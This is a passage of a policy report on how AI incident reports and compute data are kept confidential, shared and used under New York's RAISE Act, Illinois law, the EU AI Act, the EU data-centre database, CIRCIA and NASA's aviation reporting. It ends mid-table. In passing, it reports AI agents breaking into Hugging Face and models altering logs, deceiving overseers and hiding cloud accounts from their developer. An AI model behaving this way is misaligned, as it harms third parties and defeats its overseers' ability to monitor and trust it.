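The second, wider gap is that neither exemption mentions the disclosure statements, and section 1428 has no exemption of its own. That section only keeps the contact details out of the published list, which doesn't clearly stop someone from requesting the statements themselves.

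The general records law applies to anything outside the exemptions. State records are open by default, but an agency may withhold them on certain grounds. The ground most useful to a company covers trade secrets and commercial information whose release would cause "substantial injury" to its competitive position. Other grounds cover personal privacy, people's safety and the security of government computer systems. A company submitting a document required by law can ask for it to be protected as a trade secret or commercial information, giving its reasons in writing. The agency must then notify the company and give it a chance to object before releasing the document.

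The competitive-injury test resembles the one the US Supreme Court dropped from the federal law in 2019, and it is harder to meet than the current federal test. A private company might struggle to show that disclosing a list of its large shareholders would help a rival. It would have a better chance of withholding the names of individual investors, who can claim privacy.

Compute figures would raise the same issue. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could add training compute or chip counts to the form without new legislation. No specific exemption would cover these figures. A company could show fairly easily that disclosing its chip count and utilization rate would help competitors. This would be harder to show for total training compute alone, because anyone can already tell from the public list that the company has passed 10^26 operations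 or set out to do so.

A quarterly summary that fell outside the exemption would get uneven protection from disclosure. The safety ground might cover a passage on how a model helped with a pathogen. The competitive-injury ground would not cover a sentence admitting that nobody had reviewed the logs for a month, because embarrassment to the company does not count as competitive injury.

DIGIT can't fix either gap by regulation, because the records law recognizes special exemptions only where a state or federal statute creates them. It could promise to resist requests, but the grounds for withholding allow it to refuse and don't require it to.

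### Sending reports to other states

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York use its broad sharing power to exchange confidential AI safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. His premise is that companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model. If states didn't share reports, few outsiders would learn about risks from such models, and states without an AI law have no filings of their own.

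New York's department is well placed to do this. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state financial regulators, includes regulators from all 50 states and the District of Columbia, according to its *2024 annual report*. It runs the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), where mortgage lenders and other nonbank firms get licensed. Examiners and companies exchange inspection documents through the State Examination System, which is attached to NMLS. These two platforms fit the idea best.

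Their main attraction is legal protection for confidential documents. Under the SAFE Act of 2008, the federal law behind the licensing system, a document that is confidential or privileged under state or federal law stays so after a regulator puts it in the system. Officials who oversee mortgages or other financial services can share it with one another without losing that protection. If a state's public-records law offers less confidentiality, the federal rule overrides it. A New York examiner can therefore share a lender's confidential file with a colleague in a state with broader public-records laws without making it available to journalists there.

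If that protection carried over to AI reports, it would solve most of the problem, but there are two reasons for doubt.

The protection for sharing reports covers officials with authority over mortgages or financial services. California's AI filings go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no such authority. The California official with an account on the system works for the state's financial regulator and has no role under SB 53. New York is unusual in having one department handle both financial regulation and AI filings, so a channel that works for New York may send reports to the wrong agency in other states.

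The federal law keeps existing confidentiality requirements in force, and the other doubt is whether New York's reports are subject to any. New York's exemption allows the office to refuse a records request, but it doesn't clearly forbid the office to release a report. For reports on internal use, the duty to limit access looks like a confidentiality requirement. For an incident report about a chatbot on sale to the public, a court might find no requirement that would still apply after the report is shared. A court might also be reluctant to use a mortgage law to override another state's rules on AI records, although the federal text isn't limited to documents about mortgages.

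### When a report crosses the state line

Suppose the federal protection does not apply. DIGIT sends the report on the altered logs to a financial regulator in a state with no frontier AI law, and a reporter requests the report from both agencies. DIGIT refuses, relying on an exemption that applies only to New York agencies. The other regulator must apply its own state's records law, which might protect trade secrets and bank examinations. A description of a model deceiving its overseers may be neither, so the regulator releases it.

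Besides public release, another risk is that the receiving state's attorney general could use the report in a consumer-protection case, since New York attaches no purpose limit that would follow the document. The recipient might also keep the report for decades or pass it to a legislator. New York might not hear about any of this.

The number of readers would also grow quickly. CSBS's *Networked Supervision* contrasts the way states used to contact one another individually with a network that shares information with all regulators "simultaneously". That is sensible for a lender with licenses in 30 states. But if each of 51 regulators gave four people access to an AI report, 204 people outside the original office could open it, and the report would be only as secure as it was at the least secure regulator.

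The usual remedy is an agreement between the agencies. Setting one up can take months and sometimes years, according to CSBS's *How State and Federal Regulators Share Information* (2024). One model is the *Cooperative Interstate Agreement for the Supervision of State-Chartered Credit Unions* from NASCUS, the association of state credit-union regulators. Under it, information shared between states stays confidential and remains the property of the authority that supplied it, and one home state keeps the main responsibility for each institution. An AI version could require the recipient to refer every records request to New York and to delete the report by a set date. But an agreement generally can't release an agency from its own state's records law, so it helps most where that law already allows the agency to refuse such requests.

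DIGIT could avoid much of this by giving full reports only to states whose law protects the reports at least as well as New York's does, and sending other states a short warning that leaves out the company's name and the technical details. A state that learns that some model has been hiding cloud accounts from its developer can tell its agencies to check their systems, and it rarely needs the engineer's description of the incident to do that. The RAISE Act neither prevents nor requires this approach.

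The states most likely to join are those with similar laws, currently California and Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also names bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share the main features of these laws.

### Illinois as sender and recipient

Illinois matters most because, from 2028, the independent audits under SB 315, signed in July 2026, will produce a kind of report that the other two states lack. A report on whether a company actually ran its tests, reviewed its logs and followed its framework could reveal much more than a two-sentence incident report.

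Most companies above the threshold will probably publish one framework for all three states, and New York's attorney general can enforce it. An Illinois auditor's finding that a company skipped its weekly log reviews would therefore be strong evidence for a case in New York. Using audit findings this way might make the audits more effective, but it might also lead companies to argue over every sentence of a draft report or hire auditors who put less in writing.

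The RAISE Act's exemptions wouldn't protect the audit report once it reached Albany. They cover reports that developers or the public submit under section 1422 and reports that the office sends out, but not documents that arrive from another state. New York's records law exempts material passed between agencies, but only New York agencies. In *Town of Waterford v. Department of Environmental Conservation* (2012), the state's highest court held that this exemption did not cover documents exchanged with the federal Environmental Protection Agency. It presumably wouldn't cover documents from an Illinois agency either. The office would have to rely on the exemption for competitive injury, which protects trade secrets much better than it protects information about failures of oversight.

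Illinois law would determine whether a New York report held by Illinois is protected from disclosure. Illinois's general records law protects commercial information if the business supplied it under a claim of confidentiality and its release would cause competitive harm. A developer that expects its reports to be shared should therefore mark its New York filings as confidential, even where New York's exemption doesn't require it. Any exemption that Illinois gives its own developers' reports would protect a New York report only if its wording covered reports received from other states.

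The same logic applies to Illinois's audit reports, because an exemption from Illinois's records law doesn't bind a recipient elsewhere. Illinois could attach conditions before sharing an audit, and it has more reason than New York to do so because audit reports contain more information.

### Rules the office could still write

The office has broad power to make regulations and could use them to set the details of access. The guide in National Law Review, published after the attorney general's announcement in mid-November, refers companies to the department's guidance, not to regulations, for the quarterly deadlines. Guidance is quicker to issue than regulations but also easier to change, so it gives companies less assurance about how officials will treat a report several years from now.

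Regulations could define who counts as "authorized", require a record of each person who opens a report, and set a deletion date for the office's copy. They could also require the office to consider trade-secret risks, which the Act only allows it to do. They couldn't easily control what the attorney general does with a report she has received, because the office's rules govern the office and the companies it regulates.

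Section 1429 also lets the office consider additional reporting, including "post-critical safety incident information" and plans for sharing it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that state laws require developers to report incidents, but not to carry out any particular investigation or keep particular evidence. Additional reporting could close that gap. In the coding-model case, a rule could require the company to preserve the altered logs and send a fuller account after 30 days. But the fuller account would be more sensitive than the first report, and its protection is less certain. The exemption covers incident reports submitted under section 1422, so a company filing under a section 1429 rule would depend on a court treating its follow-up as part of the original report.

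New York, like California, can accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that such clauses, which Illinois also has, may make courts less likely to find that a future federal law displaces the state ones. Unlike California, New York requires a developer that follows the federal standard to send DIGIT a copy of each incident report at the same time as it sends the original to federal officials.

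The copy keeps New York informed but creates a second file under different rules. If Congress passed Moran's bill, the bill's limits on use would protect the federal report, but DIGIT would hold its copy under a state law that directs it to consider sending the report to the attorney general. The developer would argue that the federal limits cover the copy because it contains the same information, and the state would respond that it received the copy under its own law.

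## European Union: AI model files and data-centre figures

The European Union leaves the most detailed AI file with the developer until an official asks for it. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must write this technical documentation and keep it up to date. Data-centre operators, by contrast, must send figures to a central database every year under an energy-efficiency law. Both kinds of information can reach the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also enforces competition law and approves large mergers. The rules on what the Commission may do with a file therefore matter at least as much as the rules on whom it may show the file to.

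### What AI companies must hold or send

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, and a law firm's marked-up copy, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current wording. There are four main duties:

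- Under Article 53, every provider keeps technical documentation ready for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training compute, training time and energy use.
- Under Article 52, a provider notifies the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act then presumes that the model poses systemic risk.
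- Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- Under Article 91, providers answer the Commission's requests for the documentation, or for anything else it needs to check compliance.

Developers who release a model openly, weights included, don't have to keep the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

The two-week notification period starts when the company learns that the model will pass the threshold, which can be before training begins. The 50,000-chip run in the earlier example performs about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day and passes 10^25 on its sixth day, but a company that has set aside 50,000 chips for 90 days knows in advance that this will happen. The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means a compute figure. The Commission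 may therefore learn about a model months before any customer does. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but doing so means revealing more about it. The Commission also publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last item goes beyond California's and New York's definitions. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak of personal data might qualify.

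However, the Act doesn't apply to the testing of models before they go on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased model, so OpenAI had a reasonable argument that Article 55 did not oblige it to report the attack. Providers must assess systemic risks that arise during development as well as use, but unlike the laws of California and New York, the Act itself doesn't require them to send regular summaries of those assessments.

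The penalties are much larger than in the United States, where California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A provider that ignores an Article 91 request, or gives a wrong or incomplete answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

### Which reader gets which item

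One annex of the EU AI Act lists what a model provider must document for officials, and another lists what it must give to downstream firms that build products on the model. The documentation form in the EU's code of practice shows which of these groups each item is for.

| Information | Downstream firms | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, input and output formats, origin of training data | Yes | On request | On request |
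| Training compute, training time, energy use | Not required | On request | On request |
| Evaluation results for models with systemic risk | Not required | On request | On request |
| Notice that a model has passed 10^25 operations | Not required | Not automatic | Always |
| Serious incidents | Not required | "As appropriate" | Always |

A downstream firm, which may also compete with the model's provider, learns how large the model is but not the most revealing figures, the compute and energy used in training. Together, those two figures would help it estimate which generation of chip the provider used.

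National authorities can also get the information through the AI Office. Suppose a regulator is investigating a hiring tool built on another company's model, and the model's developer won't explain how it filtered its training data. Once the regulator has made all appropriate efforts to get the answer, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant to whether the tool breaks the rules. It could share the pages about data filtering and withhold the compute figures. The Office can assess the request against the regulator's written reasons, which the American state laws don't require.

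Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can see documents about certain high-risk AI systems when they need them to do their jobs. Since July they have had to request these documents from the national market surveillance authority (the regulator that checks products on sale), which gets them from the company if necessary.

The strictest access rules protect police forces and border agencies. If such an agency develops its own high-risk system, for example to recognize faces, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only regulators with the right security clearance may read it. The EU's database of high-risk systems is mostly public, but it has a secure non-public section for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Under Article 49(4), only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise such systems may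 see that section. Most duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so the section probably holds little yet.

Requiring security clearance and on-site reading would suit frontier models too. A description of how a company protects its model weights would be at least as useful to a thief as the documentation of a border-control system, but the Act gives that description only the general protection of Article 78.

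### Confidentiality and deletion under Article 78

Article 78 sets confidentiality rules for the Commission, national regulators and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act, including outside experts whom the AI Office hires to test models. They must handle the file in a way that protects trade secrets, investigations, legal proceedings and national security. The article sets no penalty for leaks, leaving that to other EU and national law. It also allows disclosures permitted by the EU's trade-secrets directive, such as a whistleblower revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

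Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must secure the data, and they must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. None of the American laws and proposals covered so far gives an agency such a duty.

This works well alongside the retention periods for developers. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Signatories of the code of practice keep their old forms for just as long. An official can therefore delete a file this year and ask for it again in five years. (For a European provider that hasn't signed the code, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives no number of years.)

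The weakness of the deletion duty is that the authority alone decides when it no longer needs the data. Suppose the AI Office requests a company's compute logs to check whether a model passed 10^25 operations. Once it has the answer, it should delete the logs. But if the request gives its purpose as monitoring compliance, the Office could keep them for as long as the model is on sale and for several years afterwards, in case it starts proceedings. So the retention period depends largely on how broadly an official words the request. National archive laws could extend it, because the duty applies "in accordance with applicable Union or national law".

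Article 91 requires the Commission to state a purpose and a legal basis in each request for information. But the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, and the Act doesn't require a stated purpose for that. A company that volunteers its chip count in that dialogue will find it harder to argue later that the purpose for holding the figure has ended.

Article 78 is fairly permissive about sharing within the EU. It preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, and companies' duties to provide information under national criminal law. Sharing with regulators outside the EU must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements, and the recipient must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. New York's office can send a report to any governmental entity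 without such a condition. New York might have trouble qualifying as a recipient under the European rule, because its exemptions from public-records requests probably don't cover documents it receives from elsewhere.

### Does the Act limit how officials use a file?

Article 78 doesn't mention use. That is unusual, because several neighbouring EU laws have an explicit purpose limit.

The best-known is Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, which covers information that officials gather through requests, interviews and inspections in the Commission's investigations of cartels and abuses of market power. A parallel clause for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), reproduced in Law Insider's *Professional secrecy*, has the same core rule, that such information "shall be used only for the purpose for which it was acquired". The limit also applies when authorities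 share information. According to *Exchange of information*, from Hungary's competition authority (GVH), the receiving authority may use the information to penalize companies only for the purpose for which its counterpart collected it.

The Merger Regulation is narrower still and limits the use of information to the particular request, investigation or hearing (Better Regulation, *Article 17 Professional secrecy*). The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, lists the secondary uses it allows, according to the extract at Better Regulation.

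| Law | Permitted uses of the information |
|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003 on competition | The purpose for which officials acquired it |
| Merger Regulation | The request, investigation or hearing in question |
| Digital Markets Act | That Act; for notices of planned acquisitions, also merger control; for audits of consumer profiling, also data protection |
| AI Act, Article 75a: certain AI products | "The purpose of this Regulation" |
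| AI Act, Articles 78 and 91: model documentation | No limit stated |

Lawmakers added the fourth of these rules, Article 75a, in July 2026. It gives the AI Office new powers over AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It also restricts the use of information that the Office collects with those powers. The Office can therefore hold two files on a company that makes both a model and a chatbot, and only the chatbot file has a purpose limit. The compute figures are in the model file.

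Even for the chatbot file, the limit covers only information collected under Article 75a, so it doesn't clearly cover the serious incident reports that companies submit under Article 75. The permitted purpose is also very broad. Under Article 1, the Act aims to improve the internal market, promote trustworthy AI, support innovation, and protect health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. An energy planner could argue that environmental protection covers her work, though a tax inspector would struggle to show that any of these aims covers his.

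A court might still read a purpose limit into Article 78. A company could point out that officials must state the purpose of a request, may ask only for what is strictly necessary and must delete the data when the purpose ends. It could argue that these rules would mean little if another department could use the file for something else in the meantime. The Commission could reply that lawmakers know how to write a purpose limit, since they wrote one for chatbots in 2026 but did not add one for models. The company's argument seems stronger for uses far removed from the original purpose, such as tax.

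It is weaker for competition law, because the Act provides for that use. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities must report every year to the Commission and national competition authorities any information they come across that may interest competition enforcers. If the regulator investigating the hiring tool learned that the model's developer had an exclusive deal with a cloud company, it would have to report the deal.

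A limit on use is especially important here because the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. If the Office shows a compute file to the Commission officials who review mergers, the file hasn't left the institution that received it. A rule against disclosure may therefore not help the company, but a limit on use like the one in Regulation 1/2003 would.

Such a rule might not stop officials from acting on what they learn. In the Spanish Banks case of 1992, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national competition authorities could not use information that banks had given the Commission under the predecessor of Regulation 1/2003 as evidence in their own cases. But the Court didn't expect the authorities to forget the information, and they could use it to justify opening a national inquiry. Under an explicit limit in the AI Act, a competition official who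 learned something from a compute file might similarly be able to open a case and request the same figures under competition law. The company would still benefit from the limit, because it would know who was asking and could challenge the formal request.

### What a company can find out

Since August the Commission has been able to do more than request documents. If a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly and ask for access to its source code. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also ask a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Each of these steps creates more information that Article 78 protects.

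Article 75d gives the makers of AI products under the Office's supervision the right to see the Office's file on them when it may find against them. The two sides negotiate the terms of access, and the Office sets them if they can't agree. Trade secrets stay protected, although the Office may disclose information it needs to prove an infringement. The right doesn't cover the Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities, so a company can read the evidence against it and still not know which authorities received its information.

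Model providers' right to see their own file is less settled. The Commission must give them its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before it fines them. Article 101 doesn't mention access to the file, and it leaves the detailed procedural safeguards to further rules the Commission must adopt. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a general right to see their own file, subject to business secrecy, so providers would have some legal basis for asking. Neither the model rules nor Article 78 requires the Office to record who opens a file and why, and no outside body has the task of checking.

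### The data-centre database

The AI Act doesn't require a company's documentation to state where it trained its model. The nearest thing to a public register of computing facilities in the EU comes from energy policy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and since 2025 figures for the previous calendar year have been due each May 15. Operators file through a national scheme where their country has one.

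Each report names the site, its owner, its operator and its municipality. It gives the year and month the site opened and how much backup equipment its power and cooling systems have. The operator also reports floor area, installed computing power in kilowatts, energy and water consumption, reused heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic in and out.

The database contains no count of AI chips and no FLOP figure. Operators calculate server capacity from a standard benchmark and can use tables for ordinary processors to do so, but the method doesn't mention AI chips. The database also records buildings rather than AI developers. In a colocation centre, where customers install their own servers in rented space, the operator files the report and may collect customers' figures through an anonymous internal channel. An AI developer renting half the building would not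 appear by name.

Officials could still use these reports to estimate how many AI chips a site has and what the chips are doing. Suppose the 50,000 chips sit in a European building of their own and run all year. The site would use about 610 gigawatt-hours, an average of 70 megawatts. Dividing that average by 1.4 kilowatts per chip gives about 50,000 chips. A site that reports enormous electricity use but modest data traffic is probably training models.

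An official could also compare this database with a model's file under the AI Act. The example model's documentation would list a 90-day training run that used 150 gigawatt-hours, which again works out to about 70 megawatts. Few sites in most member states could supply that much power, so the database might reveal the building where the model was trained. This would work only for a model trained in the EU, and a short run would be harder to identify from annual figures. Neither law expressly forbids the comparison.

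Each member state can read all the entries for sites on its territory, and the Commission can read every entry. The regulation doesn't specify which ministries may see the entries, require an access log or set a deletion date for the database. Its preamble describes the purpose as planning, decision-making and assessing sustainability, but its articles don't restrict how officials use the figures. Operators have to keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, which would help an inspector check a doubtful figure.

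### How single sites became confidential

The Commission and member states must keep all information about individual data centres confidential, even details that anyone could learn by visiting, such as a site's name and municipality. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole.

The preamble gives two reasons why the reported information must be confidential. The energy-efficiency directive behind the regulation exempts trade secrets and confidential business information from publication, and it provides for the European database to be publicly available in aggregated form. But the exemption protects only information that is actually secret. The database provision describes what the database shows the public, and doesn't by itself stop anyone from releasing a site's figures in another way.

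The same preamble also supports publication. It notes that the directive has member states require data-centre owners and operators to publish information about their sites, and it says three times that operators should "make public" the required information as well as send it to the database. EUDCA, the European data-centre industry association, finds the two approaches "hard to reconcile" and concludes each member state must decide which to follow when it writes the directive into national law. A site's energy use could therefore be public in one country and confidential in another.

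Two months before the Commission adopted the regulation in March 2024, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) wrote that many questions remained about the security of confidential data and about whether colocation customers could share aggregated figures with the building's operator. It also wanted operators to have until 2026 to report data from their tenants. The final text came close to granting that. In the first two reporting rounds, in 2024 and 2025, colocation operators that could not gather enough data on server and storage capacity could report for part of the floor and state how much it covered. This suggests that the Commission took the industry's concerns seriously, but it doesn't establish that the confidentiality clause came from the industry.

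The clause also affects requests for documents. EU institutions may refuse to release a document if this would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours release. Officials normally have to consider whether releasing a particular document would cause such harm, but the regulation decides this in advance for every site by classing the information as commercially confidential. The public-interest test probably still applies, because a regulation that the Commission adopts under delegated powers can't change the EU's general law on access to documents.

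Journalists and researchers might have more success requesting data from national authorities under the EU's directive on environmental information. The directive requires authorities to weigh the public interest in each case, and they cannot cite commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions into the environment. Operators measure the energy from backup generators separately, so someone studying air pollution around a data centre might get that figure more easily than the site's total electricity use.

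Some secrecy is justified because exact locations and details of backup power would help a saboteur, and a rival could estimate a site's business from its server capacity and traffic. These reasons apply less to annual water use. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission listed consumers among those who "need reliable information from data centres", but a consumer who lives near a large site can't get its water figure from the European database.

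### What the totals give away

Aggregation protects some sites much better than others. For each country, the Commission publishes the number of reporting data centres, how many fall into each size class, and their total installed power, energy consumption and water consumption. It also publishes average efficiency figures, weighted by energy use. It may break a country's averages down by data-centre type or size only if the category contains at least three sites.

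That minimum doesn't apply to the national totals. If only one data centre in a country has to report, the national total is that site's energy consumption. If there are two, each operator can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

A large new site can also show up in the annual changes. For example, a country's total might rise from 900 to 1,500 gigawatt-hours in the year when its number of data centres above 10 megawatts goes from four to five. If the older sites changed little, the new one uses about 600 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 68 megawatts. A reader who suspects that it is an AI cluster can estimate that it holds nearly 49,000 chips.

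An average can roughly reveal one site's figure in a similar way when that site dominates. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a lower figure means less energy goes to cooling and other overheads. Suppose three very large sites use 600, 30 and 20 gigawatt-hours, with PUEs of 1.10, 1.50 and 1.60. The weighted average is 1.13, close to the largest site's 1.10.

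In a country with hundreds of sites, one more would hardly change the total, so the public learns almost nothing about individual facilities. The published size classes don't help either, because the top one starts at 10 megawatts and would group a 12-megawatt site with the 70-megawatt cluster. Researchers could not use these tables to work out how much of Europe's AI computing is in each country.

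The gap matters for the scheme's next stage, a rating for data centres. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls meaningful performance standards premature and potentially harmful, and warns that they could distort the market. It may be right, since operators have filed only a few rounds of reports, and water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse affect one another. But to test the claim, an outside researcher would need figures for individual sites, which only the operators, the Commission and the member state concerned have.

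## Cyber and aviation incident reports: limits on use against the reporter

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of March 2022 explicitly limits how reports of cyberattacks can be used, a protection that the AI Act's model files lack. The law covers 16 sectors, including energy, finance and health care. A covered company must tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. This duty doesn't begin until CISA issues a final rule, but the protections for reports are already in the U.S. Code (*Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2022).

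These reports contain far more detail than the four fields on New York's AI form. A company must describe, as far as it can, which systems the attackers reached, which flaws they exploited, what defenses were in place and how the attack affected its business.

### Many readers, few uses

CISA must make each report available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, so a report may have dozens of readers. The main protection is a closed list of purposes. Federal officials may disclose, keep and use the information only to:

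- protect computer systems;
- identify a cyber threat or a security flaw;
- respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm;
- deal with a serious threat to a child;
- prevent, investigate or prosecute a crime arising out of the reported incident, or certain other crimes such as identity theft and espionage.

Suppose thieves break into a covered company's cluster of 50,000 chips and the company describes the cluster in its report. An export-control officer might read the description but couldn't use it to check the company's chip licenses, and a tax official couldn't use it to value the equipment. The Act sets no deletion date, but the list also limits retention, because it gives an agency no authority to keep the report once no listed purpose remains.

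A separate clause bars regulators, including state, local and tribal ones, from using information about an incident obtained "solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate or penalize the company. California's attorney general, who may use an SB 53 filing against the company that filed it, could not use a CIRCIA report that way. Regulators may still draw on reports when they write general cybersecurity rules.

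CIRCIA bars regulators from using incident information against the reporting company only if they obtained it "solely" through reporting "directly to the Agency", meaning CISA. If patients complain to a state regulator about a hospital breach, the regulator can act on what it learned from them. The bar also doesn't apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA. CIRCIA excuses companies from reporting to CISA if they must already send similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable and that agency has a sharing agreement with CISA. A bank that used this exception would avoid a second report, but it would probably lose the protection, since its regulator would have received the information directly from the bank.

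Three other protections concern people outside the regulatory agencies:

- **Public records.** Reports are exempt from FOIA and from state, tribal and local equivalents. A company may also designate its report as commercial information, which avoids the doubt about whether an account of a failure qualifies.
- **Legal privilege.** Filing a report doesn't waive any privilege or trade-secret protection. Normally a company that shows its lawyers' analysis to an outsider risks having to show it to opponents in court.
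- **Court cases.** Nobody may sue a company merely for filing. Courts and regulators may not receive the report in evidence, and opponents can't obtain it through discovery. The same applies to drafts and other records that the company created solely to prepare the report.

The last protection seems to cover criminal trials too, so a prosecutor could use a report to find a hacker but would have to prove the case with other evidence. Records that exist for other reasons, such as server logs or an old audit that warned about the flaw, remain available to a plaintiff, as in Moran's AI incident bill.

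CIRCIA also gives Congress a limited check on how officials use the reports. Once the rule takes effect, CISA's director must brief congressional leaders and two committees every month, and each briefing must summarize the known uses of the reports. The Act doesn't require a log of who opened them.

### The subpoena exception

CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report. If CISA's director has reason to believe that a company failed to report an incident, CISA can ask the company about it, and the answer gets the same protection as a report. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena. The director may then give the attorney general or a regulator the information the company provides under the subpoena, and they may use it for a prosecution or an enforcement action.

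Suppose a pipeline company should have reported an attack by March 5, and CISA asks about it on April 1. If the company gives a full answer on April 3, regulators can't use that answer to penalize it, even though it is four weeks late. If the company ignores the request and gives the same answer under subpoena on April 10, regulators can use it. This gives companies a good reason to disclose the facts eventually but a weak one to report them within the 72-hour deadline.

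### What must be reported

CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and had 18 months to finish it. It missed that deadline and a later target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Such reviews can take up to 90 days, in this case until December 30. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

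CISA estimated that its proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule would cover any organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus some smaller ones. At town halls in June, many participants asked CISA to drop the size test, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). Participants also objected that companies would have to report incidents on systems unrelated to critical infrastructure, which could flood CISA with reports of little value. If one covered organization in 20 filed once a year, CISA would receive about 43 reports a day and would have to review each one immediately.

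Some participants warned that a collection of reports describing companies' defenses and unrepaired flaws would be a security risk. CISA was open to suggestions for narrowing the contents of the reports. It did not offer the same for the definition of an incident, but asked critics to propose specific wording.

Companies also want CIRCIA to fit with the reports they already owe to health regulators, securities regulators and others. The proposal identified no existing requirement similar enough to excuse a company from filing with CISA. In September, Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into the problem. A broad exception may leave companies worse off if their reports then go to a regulator that can use the reports against them.

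Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, expects similar difficulty in settling the meaning of "critical safety incident" in AI laws, since the meaning of a reportable incident under CIRCIA remains unsettled after four years.

A deeper problem with copying CIRCIA for AI is that it mostly protects victims. If it had been in force in July and had covered Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to report the attack by OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI would have had no duty to report as the attacker. Lawmakers can easily justify leniency towards a company that criminals have robbed, but an AI developer would usually be asking for leniency for what its own product did. CIRCIA also excludes events that put a system in imminent danger without compromising it, so it offers little guidance on near misses.

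### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation is a closer comparison, because pilots report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

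The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power over licenses, to receive the reports instead. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA analysts read the report, may call the reporter with questions, and then stamp the strip with the date and return it as proof of filing. NASA also removes or generalizes details that could identify the people involved, such as exact dates. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, a newsletter article about AI incident reports, points out that this happens before anyone else sees the report. Researchers can search the resulting accounts in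 a public database. In New York and California, by contrast, officials know the name of the company reporting an AI incident, and the public can't see the report.

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report, "or information derived therefrom", in an enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes. Under a separate policy, the FAA waives the penalty for a violation that it discovers by other means if the pilot filed a report within ten days.

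Suppose a pilot climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude and radar records it. Her protection depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Can the FAA use her report? | Can it suspend her license? |
|---|---|---|
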